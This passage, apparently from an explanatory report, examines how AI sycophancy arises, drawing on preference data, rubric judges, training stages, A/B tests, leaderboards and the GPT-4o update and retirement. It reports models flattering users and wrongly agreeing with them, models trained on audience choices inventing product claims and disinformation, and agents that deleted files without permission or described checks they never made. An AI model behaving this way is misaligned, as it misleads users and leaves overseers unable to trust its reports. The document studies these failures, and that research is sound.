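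The best-known figure from this work, that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, is actually a gap in percentage points. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* also describes models as "49 percent more likely" to affirm a user's view. On general requests for advice, humans endorsed the person's action in 39% of the answers that took a clear side. A 49% increase would put the models at about 58%, but in the study's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), their rates range from 77% to 94% and average about 87%. That is more than twice the human rate, a gap of 48 points. The 49 may be an average of this gap and those on two other sets of prompts, 51 and 47.

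These rates exclude answers that were neutral or endorsed the action only implicitly, which made up 57% to 86% of answers to the requests for advice, depending on the model. When those answers are included, the models explicitly endorsed the action in about 25% of answers on average and humans in about 12%, by the preprint's counts. The models' rate is still about double, but the gap is only 13 points, and two of the smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen, were roughly level with humans.

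The other two sets of prompts test more obvious cases. One consists of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and in every post the community decided that the writer had. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The other set contains statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed 47% of the statements on which they took a clear side.

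In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and the other to treat them as unreasonable.

| Effect of the agreeing reply, compared with the disagreeing one | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
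|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right, on a 7-point scale | +1.5 to +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, on a 7-point scale | −1.0 to −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Rated quality of the reply | 9–15% higher | 9% higher |

People who had talked to the agreeing chatbot about a real conflict also rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. When participants wrote letters to the other person in an imagined dispute, 75% of those who had read a disagreeing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a human made them trust it less but didn't reduce its influence on their judgment.

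The ratings of quality matter most for training because they resemble the ratings developers collect. Participants clearly preferred the agreeing chatbot, but the alternative was harsh. The disagreeing chatbot had instructions to regard the user's behaviour as "morally unacceptable", whereas a good adviser would often find some fault on both sides. Cheng and colleagues included no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. The experiments therefore don't establish how people would rate the tactful candour that the developers ask for in their written principles.

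Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), describes Hall and Hart's 2026 study in *Computers in Human Behavior*, in which 438 participants discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One validated their view, one challenged it, and the third was an unmodified popular model. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth.

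Participants reacted to the default model much as they did to the validating one. Hall and Hart suggest that people's wish for validation has helped make chatbots this way. That fits their results, but an experiment on finished chatbots can't show how training produced them. Participants also reported their own learning, so some may have felt challenged without understanding the problem better. Even so, asking users "Did you enjoy this conversation?" would have led a developer to reward a different chatbot than asking "Did you learn anything?"

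### What the preference data contain

People who enjoy agreement in an experiment may not often choose it in the comparisons that developers use for training. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three public collections of such comparisons. Crowdworkers made the choices in HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected. In Chatbot Arena, ordinary users vote between two answers, and in Community Alignment, people from five countries choose among four.

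The team's main objection to earlier work is that agreement is often right. If the café owner correctly says that the rent is too high, the model should agree. The team therefore used an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to place each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader's judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched people's on about 92% of 398 test examples.

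| Collection | Preferred answer more validating | Equally validating | Less validating | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties were the most common result in every collection. Much of the preference for validation also came from cases where the user was right. On valid factual claims, the gap in favor of validation was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 4 points in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple explanation that people generally prefer flattery and models learn it from them.

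The detailed results are less reassuring for Chatbot Arena. On invalid claims about morals or relationships, where a model ought to push back, its gap was 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Its gap also grew from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high, while in HH-RLHF it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. Chatbot Arena's voters are real users judging answers to their own prompts, so its data is the closest of the three collections to the ratings a chatbot company gathers from its customers. Shapira and colleagues expect this kind of data to be the most biased, but the collections differ in too many other ways for these results to confirm their conjecture.

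A modest gap in the data can also have a large effect on a model. In both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, when one answer was more validating than the other, people chose it about 59% of the time. That is close to the café example, where hard training turned a 60% vote into 98%. People also choose answers for their accuracy, clarity and much else, so the example exaggerates the effect. The Meta team studied these choices but didn't train a model on them, and the size of the gaps alone doesn't show how much sycophancy they would produce.

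Even a preference for justified agreement can do harm if the reward model learns from it to favor agreement in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that this may happen when the data contain mostly valid claims, since agreeing with a valid claim is usually justified and so gets rewarded. They suggest that developers check the balance of valid and invalid claims in the data and adjust it before training.

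### Replacing human raters with automated judges

A developer can avoid human raters' biases by having another AI model judge the answers against a written rubric. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for this kind of feedback. However, the Meta study shows that a rubric can unintentionally introduce a similar bias.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values that they expected to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They asked Claude Opus to write a rubric for each value and did not mention sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that validated the user's views, and the social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. Claude also wrote an opposite rubric for each value that put the value last.

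The team then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for 1,000 steps with a judge that followed either a rubric favouring a value or the opposite rubric. The copies trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of the test messages, compared with 36.9% for the copies trained on the opposite rubrics. The difference of 2.95 percentage points is small, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew throughout training, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500. Supportiveness had the largest effect, at 6 points.

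A copy trained with a neutral judge scored 37.9%, so emphasising these values added about two points. When the researchers picked 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions. Telling a judge to reward kindness therefore doesn't necessarily produce flattery, but a developer should check how the rubric defines kindness. Some training prompts came from Chatbot Arena users, but an AI judge gave all the rewards, so the added sycophancy came from the rubrics and not from users' approval.

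### What was there before feedback

Since the formula multiplies the reward's effect by the starting model's probabilities, some sycophancy may come from earlier stages of training. Researchers have disagreed about how much. Sharma and colleagues found that people tended to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, even after the analysis controlled for truthfulness. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency.

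Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, suggest that the two sides were measuring different behaviours. The researchers tested 13 versions of openly available models from five families. They tested the base model from every family, which has only been pretrained, and for some families also the versions after supervised fine-tuning and after preference training. The questions were multiple choice, so the researchers could read the probability of each option directly.

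In one test, Yao and colleagues included a claim such as "I think the answer is B" in the prompt before the model had answered. They separately measured the "gap", which is the initial lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one in log-probability, and the "push", which is how much the claim reduces that lead. The answer changes only if the push is greater than the gap. If the gap is 3 and the push is 2, the model keeps its answer, though the claim has influenced it.

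Claims already pushed every base model towards the suggested answer. These models also ranked sources much as their later versions did, for example by giving more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger with a poor record. The researchers compared the direction of ten such rankings before and after the later stages of training, and it matched in 196 of 200 comparisons across models and sets of questions. Part of this push has little to do with deference, since mentioning an option without claiming it was correct had at least half the effect of the professor's statement.

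Later training made the models much more confident, with their preferred answers leading the alternatives by two to twenty times as much. As a result, released models often changed their answers less than base models did, even when a claim shifted them just as much toward another answer. A developer that counted only changed answers might think it had reduced users' influence when it had instead made the model more confident. That confidence protects right answers from bad advice but also makes wrong answers harder to correct.

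In the other test, the user responded to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", and gave no reason or alternative. Base models mostly kept their correct answers. Every later version gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, even when the two were equally sure. Released models abandoned between 6% and 52% of their correct answers even on the fifth of questions where they were most sure.

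This habit was present after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. In the Tülu-3 family, the supervised fine-tuned version gave way most often and preference training then reduced the problem, but in the OLMo-2 family preference training made it worse. This difference fits Shapira and colleagues' argument that the effect of preference training depends on which answers the reward favours.

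Human approval may still have indirectly influenced the earlier stage, if some of the example answers came from models trained on people's ratings. A new model could then learn to give way to users by imitating those answers, before anyone has rated its own.

Yao and colleagues tested mainly small models, on questions with a single correct letter. Giving way on a quiz question is a different failure from praising a bad business plan, and may have a different cause. Still, the evidence suggests that human feedback is one of several causes of sycophancy. It can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which comparisons a developer collects and how hard it trains on them. None of these teams trained matching models with and without the comparisons that favour unjustified agreement, so how much human feedback contributes is unknown.

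### Agreement that needs no further training

A model can also become more sycophantic after training because of what it reads about the user. To measure this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues built SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages written to draw unjustified agreement from a model. Each message suits one of 953 fictional users and contains a claim that the researchers had already classified, for instance as invalid or contested. They sent the messages to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the fictional user.

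Placing the user's own profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rate rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile had little effect, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the result. The increase was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. Other researchers have also found that models agree more when they have access to a memory of the user.

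The models were most likely to wrongly agree with people who seemed least open to disagreement. Without any profile, the average rate of wrong agreement was 34% for messages that showed little openness to disagreement and 14% for those that showed a lot. In the three datasets of human choices, the preference for validating answers was also stronger when the user showed little openness.

The profiles and users in SycoDrift are synthetic, so the figures measure how sensitive the models are, not how often this happens in ordinary use. If it does happen in ordinary use, it could affect later training. A café owner whose profile mentions a lifelong dream of running a café may get a more flattering reply than a stranger would, and may be more likely to approve of it. A developer that trained on the rating without the profile would teach its next model to give that reply to everyone.

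## How usage tests, leaderboards and competition choose between versions

A developer that never trains on user ratings or other user data could still end up with a more flattering model. Companies often build several candidates for an update, test them on users and release the one that does best. If users prefer the candidate that flatters most, its manner becomes the default for everyone.

The size of the change depends on how many candidates there are, how much they differ, and how closely flattery goes with a high score in the test. If flattery and test scores both follow bell curves, the winner will on average be more flattering than the typical candidate by

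r × m × s

Here s is the standard deviation of flattery among the candidates, r is the correlation between flattery and test score, and m is the top scorer's usual lead over the average, in standard deviations, which is about 1.16 for five candidates and 1.54 for ten. Suppose the candidates flatter in 20% of conversations on average, with s = 5 percentage points and r = 0.6. Choosing the top scorer of five adds about 3.5 points. If engineers build each new set of candidates from the last winner, and each set varies as much as the one before, five updates raise flattery to about 37%, though nobody wanted this. Livestock breeders use a similar calculation to predict how breeding cows for milk will change their other traits.

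### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In its best-known failure of this kind, OpenAI trained a model using users' ratings, then used their behaviour to help choose between versions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the decision for the New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Their account begins in early 2023, when Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, had an outside company count how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues asked why that mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

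For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes. The planned improvements included better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI thinks that together they may have made the model sycophantic by weakening the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new thumbs-up signal probably amplified the effect.

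The company chose the handful of versions with the best scores for intelligence and safety and gave them to some users in an A/B test. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

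OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test scores and a winning A/B result against a few experts' impressions. It relied on the test results, which it later called the wrong decision. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day.

Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring GG, the version from late March.

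GG had a similar fault. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. OpenAI could have restored an older version, but it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. A rollback restores a whole version, so OpenAI couldn't combine those gains with an older model's behaviour. After the rollback, GG was again the default for hundreds of millions of people.

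### Whose approval each measure records

People who tried HH in the A/B test liked it, while OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. OpenAI hasn't published the data that would explain the difference, but the average response to a model can easily be positive even when a large group of users is unhappy with it.

Suppose 1,000 people try a new version, and half of them would normally return on a given day. Among the 600 who enjoy its praise, the share returning rises from 50% to 55%, which adds 30 people. Another 350 don't care either way. The last 50 can't stand it, and their rate falls from 50% to 20%, which removes 15. The number returning each day rises from 500 to 515, or 3%, so the new version wins the test. Yet 5% of users can't stand it. OpenAI said that 500 million people a week used ChatGPT in spring 2025, so 5% would have been 25 million.

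Users may also have tired of the praise after many conversations. OpenAI admitted that it had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Test users also see only their own conversations, so the café owner can't tell that the model calls every plan bold, whereas people on a public forum can compare the compliments they received.

| Measure | Whose reaction it records | What it leaves out |
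|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Users who bother to click | Everyone else, and the reason for the click |
| Side-by-side preference | Test users who compare two answers | How the same manner wears over weeks |
| Daily or weekly return | Every test user | Whether people return from satisfaction, need or habit |
| Expert testers' impressions | A few employees who know the written principles | What most users like |
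| Public complaints | Users who post, usually after release | Users who are content, or who don't notice a harm |

HH did better on the first three measures, or probably would have, because they record what test users did. Only the last two recorded objections, and OpenAI had no agreed way to weigh an objection against a percentage. It has since changed its release process to give such objections more weight.

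Public complaints are not a reliable guide to what everyone wants either. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025 on a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. Many users found ChatGPT's praise irritating, and some called it dangerous. Others, particularly people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation, sought affirming answers and valued them. Users can also notice a real fault but attribute it to the wrong version. One user remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and later versions as too agreeable, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account.

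Daily return has a more serious weakness, because harm can count as success. Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not be the cause, since lonely people may use chatbots more. But someone who comes back daily out of dependence raises the figure as much as someone who comes back for good answers. OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

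Competition keeps up the demand for such figures. In October 2025, after some users complained that the less validating GPT-5 was cold, Turley told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure in its history. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

### How public leaderboards reward style

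Companies also compete on public leaderboards. The best known is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how it works. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes that one is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The site names the models only after the vote. It turns the votes into a ranking using the Bradley–Terry model, which many developers also use to train reward models. By June 2026, Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes (Arena, 2026).

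Hiding the models' names prevents people from voting for a brand, but they still respond to how an answer looks. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. Answers with more bold text won more often, even after the researchers controlled for the model and for headings, lists, emoji and code. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, or 11% after they also controlled for length and language. A varied vocabulary was associated with 17% higher odds.

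A leaderboard can correct for this with a method called style control, which LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced in August 2024. It adds terms for style to the usual comparison of two models:

log-odds that A beats B = (β_A − β_B) + γ_1 Δ_1 + γ_2 Δ_2 + …

Each Δ is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as the number of headings, and each γ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The β terms measure voters' preference for each model after accounting for these features, and the site ranks models by them. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, a lead of 0.41 in log-odds, and A typically uses one standard deviation more bold text. At the French rate of 19%, the bold text accounts for 0.17 of that lead. The remaining 0.23 corresponds to a win rate of 56%.

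According to Arena, when LMSYS first applied the method, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. In the French data, correcting for formatting alone moved one Mistral model from third place to twenty-fourth. The full correction, which also covered length and language, moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places.

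Style control has been the default view of Arena's main leaderboard since May 2025. It adjusts for an answer's length and its numbers of headings, list items and bold passages, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which copies the method. In August 2025, Arena turned style control off by default for models that search the web, because style seemed to affect those votes differently. In May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena also began correcting some votes for bias towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose model wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

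A correction like this depends on a judgment about what voters ought to ignore. A longer answer may be padded or more complete, and style control treats both the same way. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their adjusted rankings with outside tests of ability and found no sign that the adjustment made the rankings more accurate. They recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

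None of the four features in the default style control measures flattery, so a reply that praises the café plan in one short, plain sentence keeps any advantage it gains from the praise. Flattery seems to help on the site, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that its votes lean towards validating answers. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a version that comes closer to measuring flattery, with added terms for emoji and for how positive or negative an answer sounds. But a warm answer isn't necessarily flattering, so this version would also penalise justified encouragement.

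In July 2026, Arena launched a separate ranking that gives factual accuracy a weight of 25% alongside people's votes. The company labelled more than two million factual claims in models' answers, and it expects that inaccurate models will be essentially unable to reach the top. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that visitors have to switch this ranking on. The ranking also can't detect praise that contains no checkable claim, such as calling a plan bold.

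Arena has also begun to rank models on how they behave as agents. Its Alignment Index of October 2026 compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions with real users and counts failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports of finished work. Arena (2026) found that models improved from one generation to the next, but even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or described checks they had never made. Users might well give a thumbs-up to a confident but false report that a job is finished, so votes alone would miss some of these failures.

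### The dispute over Llama 4

In early April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Chatbot Arena, which puzzled people who tried it, because it didn't seem that good. The version on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said the leaderboard version was customised "to optimize for human preference" and criticised Meta for not making this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results and added the released version to the site.

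Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site leading up to the release. The analysis covered two million votes and 243 models. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They argued that when a company tests many variants and publishes only the best score, that score partly reflects luck. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 30%.

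Such data can help a developer train for the test. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that this benchmark has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes. LMArena also denied favouring large companies, saying any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for.

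LMArena had a good answer to the concern that a variant's high score could be due to luck. It calculated that choosing the best of 50 variants inflates a score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the excess disappears as new votes come in. An extra 11 points would predict that a model wins 51.6% of votes against an equal, instead of 50%. Since September 2025, the site has also marked the score of any model tested anonymously before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

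Such testing can also show a developer which kind of charm works. If one of 27 variants really is more charming than the rest, it will keep winning as new votes come in. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, LMArena called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models to optimise for millions of people's preferences. Whether that is right depends on whether people would endorse those preferences on reflection, which a vote cast after reading two answers can't settle. LMArena has hosted more than 300 pre-release tests, so Meta was far from alone in using voters to compare unreleased models.

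### What models learn from competing for an audience

The effects of competition are hard to isolate in real products because companies change many things at once. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated competition in three tasks. A model wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon's product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, or social media posts about news articles. It wrote two versions for each item, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini and each with a different life story, chose between them.

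El and Zou then fine-tuned the writing model on the version the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each member of the audience thought of the two versions. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,024 items for each task and tested them on another 1,024. They used GPT-4o to check the models' writing for deception, meaning false product claims in the sales task and disinformation in the other two. The table gives the results for text feedback.

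| Task and model | Wins against its untrained self | Deceptive before training | Deceptive after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. For example, the product description for a watch case didn't mention its material, and neither did the untrained model's pitch, but after training on text feedback the model advertised soft, flexible silicone. Populist rhetoric in the election task also increased in both models, for instance from 26.7% to 29.9% in Qwen.

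The best-known figures from this work make the trade-off look more clear-cut than it was. El and Zou's abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the gain comes from Llama with text feedback and the rise from Qwen with the simpler method. The percentages are also relative to low starting points. Qwen's 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, which is still large, while its 40% rise in false sales claims amounts to about four more pitches in a thousand. In the last row of the table, Llama became both more popular and less deceptive.

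The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiments with simulated people defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The trained models again won more often, and false sales claims and populism again increased. But disinformation in the election task did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly, although it had risen with the first audience.

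Researchers can use a simulated audience to study what happens when writers compete for readers who judge only the text in front of them. The simulation is cheap enough to run for thousands of choices, and its preferences between sales pitches were close to those of real people. El and Zou asked human participants which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost exactly the model's win rate in the simulation.

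The human test covered only one task and one model, and measured only how appealing people found the pitch. Participants never received the watch case, so they couldn't discover that it wasn't silicone. Real customers can return goods, warn others or complain to a regulator, and El and Zou accept that people with outside knowledge might punish fabrication and so reduce it. The simulated readers may also have liked text that resembled their own model's style. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how much deception a real market would produce. It is more informative about situations where buyers can't check what they read, as with much of the personal advice that people seek from chatbots.

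### A market whose rules the agents never learn

El and Zou's models learned directly from the audience's choices. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, found that selection can change behaviour even when the agents learn nothing. They set up populations of 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, and gave them multiplication and subtraction problems with five-digit numbers. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and were not told they were in a market.

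Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 a round for submitting any answer. In one market, it paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, it paid no fines but was charged one unit for each token it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. Claude rewrote the prompts, with instructions to vary the text and no information about the market. At the starting averages, an agent lost a little over 200 units a round in either market, so most could not last long without a better prompt.

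| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, the surviving prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word". Claude does this kind of arithmetic much better when it writes out the steps, so accuracy fell sharply as agents saved tokens, even though the market did not select for or against accuracy. HH's flattery may have spread in a similar way, if OpenAI was selecting for versions that brought users back daily and those versions also flattered more.

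The random condition tests whether rewriting favours certain prompts even without a market. Accuracy rose in that condition, though ten runs were too few to rule out chance. Some of the improvement under fines may therefore have come from Claude's habit of writing more elaborate prompts. The collapse under token charges is stronger evidence for selection because it went against that trend.

Pilgrim and colleagues designed the market to be as simple as possible. A customer who got nine wrong answers out of ten would normally stop paying, but they point out that in many fields people can't or don't check the answers. Businesses that build on a model already select in a similar way when they try out system prompts, drop those that lose money and copy those that work. This could change how the model behaves with their customers even if its developer doesn't change the weights.

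### Training that selection can undo

Selection can also favor good conduct if the environment rewards it. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model of an agent that must choose between completing its task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy of the agent. Copies that took the rewarded action multiply, and the others disappear.

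Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and conduct in 20%. A single copy does best by always choosing the task, since it then succeeds 80% of the time. But if every copy does so, the whole population dies out the first time conduct matters. If a fraction x of the copies chooses the task, the population's long-run growth rate is, apart from a constant,

0.8 log x + 0.2 log(1 − x)

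This is highest at x = 0.8, when the copies divide in the same proportions as the rewards. The average copy then succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but the population survives.

Brennan and colleagues compare three kinds of agent. The first always pursues the task, so it does well in a test environment that rewards only that, but dies out once conduct also counts. The second gives fixed weights to the task and a rule. It breaks the rule almost every time if the task is valuable enough, even where people never reward doing so. The third keeps count of what its environment has rewarded and chooses in proportion, so with enough experience it matches people's judgments. Brennan and colleagues call this process socialization.

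HH somewhat resembled the first kind of agent. It won a test that rewarded approval, then lasted three days once the wider public could object to its conduct. The parallel is loose because OpenAI replaced HH with a version that had much the same fault, and because a company that gives everyone one default model can't spread its risk by dividing copies between two policies.

The third agent's learning can wear off. If people have rewarded conduct 90 times and the task 10 times, the agent breaks the rule 10% of the time. It then moves to an environment that rewards only the task. After 40 more rewards, 50 of its 140 rewards have been for the task, and it breaks the rule 36% of the time. After 80, it does so half the time. An agent with ten times as much earlier experience would need 800 such rewards to break the rule half the time, and after 40 it would do so only about 13% of the time. Longer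 training in good conduct gives more protection, but violations become more common well before they become the agent's usual behaviour. If the agent remembers only its last 100 rewards, another 100 for the task alone erase everything it had learned about conduct, however long that took.

Brennan and colleagues found that memory and the choice of training target also mattered in experiments with small neural networks, but they don't claim that large language models work the same way. If they do, a model trained for candour will gradually lose it when the developer chooses every update by user approval and how many users return each day. The developer could slow or prevent this by also scoring candour in the tests it uses to choose between versions.

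## What user protest changed: the retirement of GPT-4o

In August 2025, ChatGPT users deliberately tried to influence OpenAI through public protest as well as clicks and return visits. The company had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated people less, and thousands of users campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o to get the old model back. They won another six months with GPT-4o and a warmer tone in its successors, but OpenAI still retired the model.

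### From GPT-5 to the retirement

On 7 August 2025, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy for the launch broadcast. Later that month, OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

Users began protesting within hours. Days later, Sam Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and OpenAI gave paying users access again. Altman also said the company would watch how many people used the model before deciding when to retire it, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their creative work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational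 style and warmth.

Subscribers who paid to keep GPT-4o for emotional support could still be switched to another model when a conversation became emotional. In September, OpenAI introduced a router, software that decides which model answers a message, and used it to send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model. Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the switch could happen mid-chat, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on 3 October the company trained GPT-5 Instant, the faster version of GPT-5, to recognise distress better and began routing such conversations to it.

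By mid-October, OpenAI was moving back towards a warmer ChatGPT. Altman announced that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that customers could then choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". That same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. GPT-5.1 followed in November with a warmer default manner. Komando (2026) writes in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* that ChatGPT has had five settings for how it talks since December 2025, and that most people have never opened them.

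On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave two weeks' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT. It explained that the improvements users had asked for were now in place and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Campaigners in the #keep4o movement called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and accused the company of breaking a promise of "plenty of notice" (*#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE*, 2026). More than 21,000 people signed a petition (Small, *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*, 2026). OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February.

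The 0.1% figure understates how popular GPT-4o was among paying users, the only people who could choose it. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. GPT-5 and its successors were also the default, so GPT-4o's share counted only people who actively selected it. OpenAI treated low use as a reason to retire the model, but it also decided how easily people could find it.

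### What the protesters wrote

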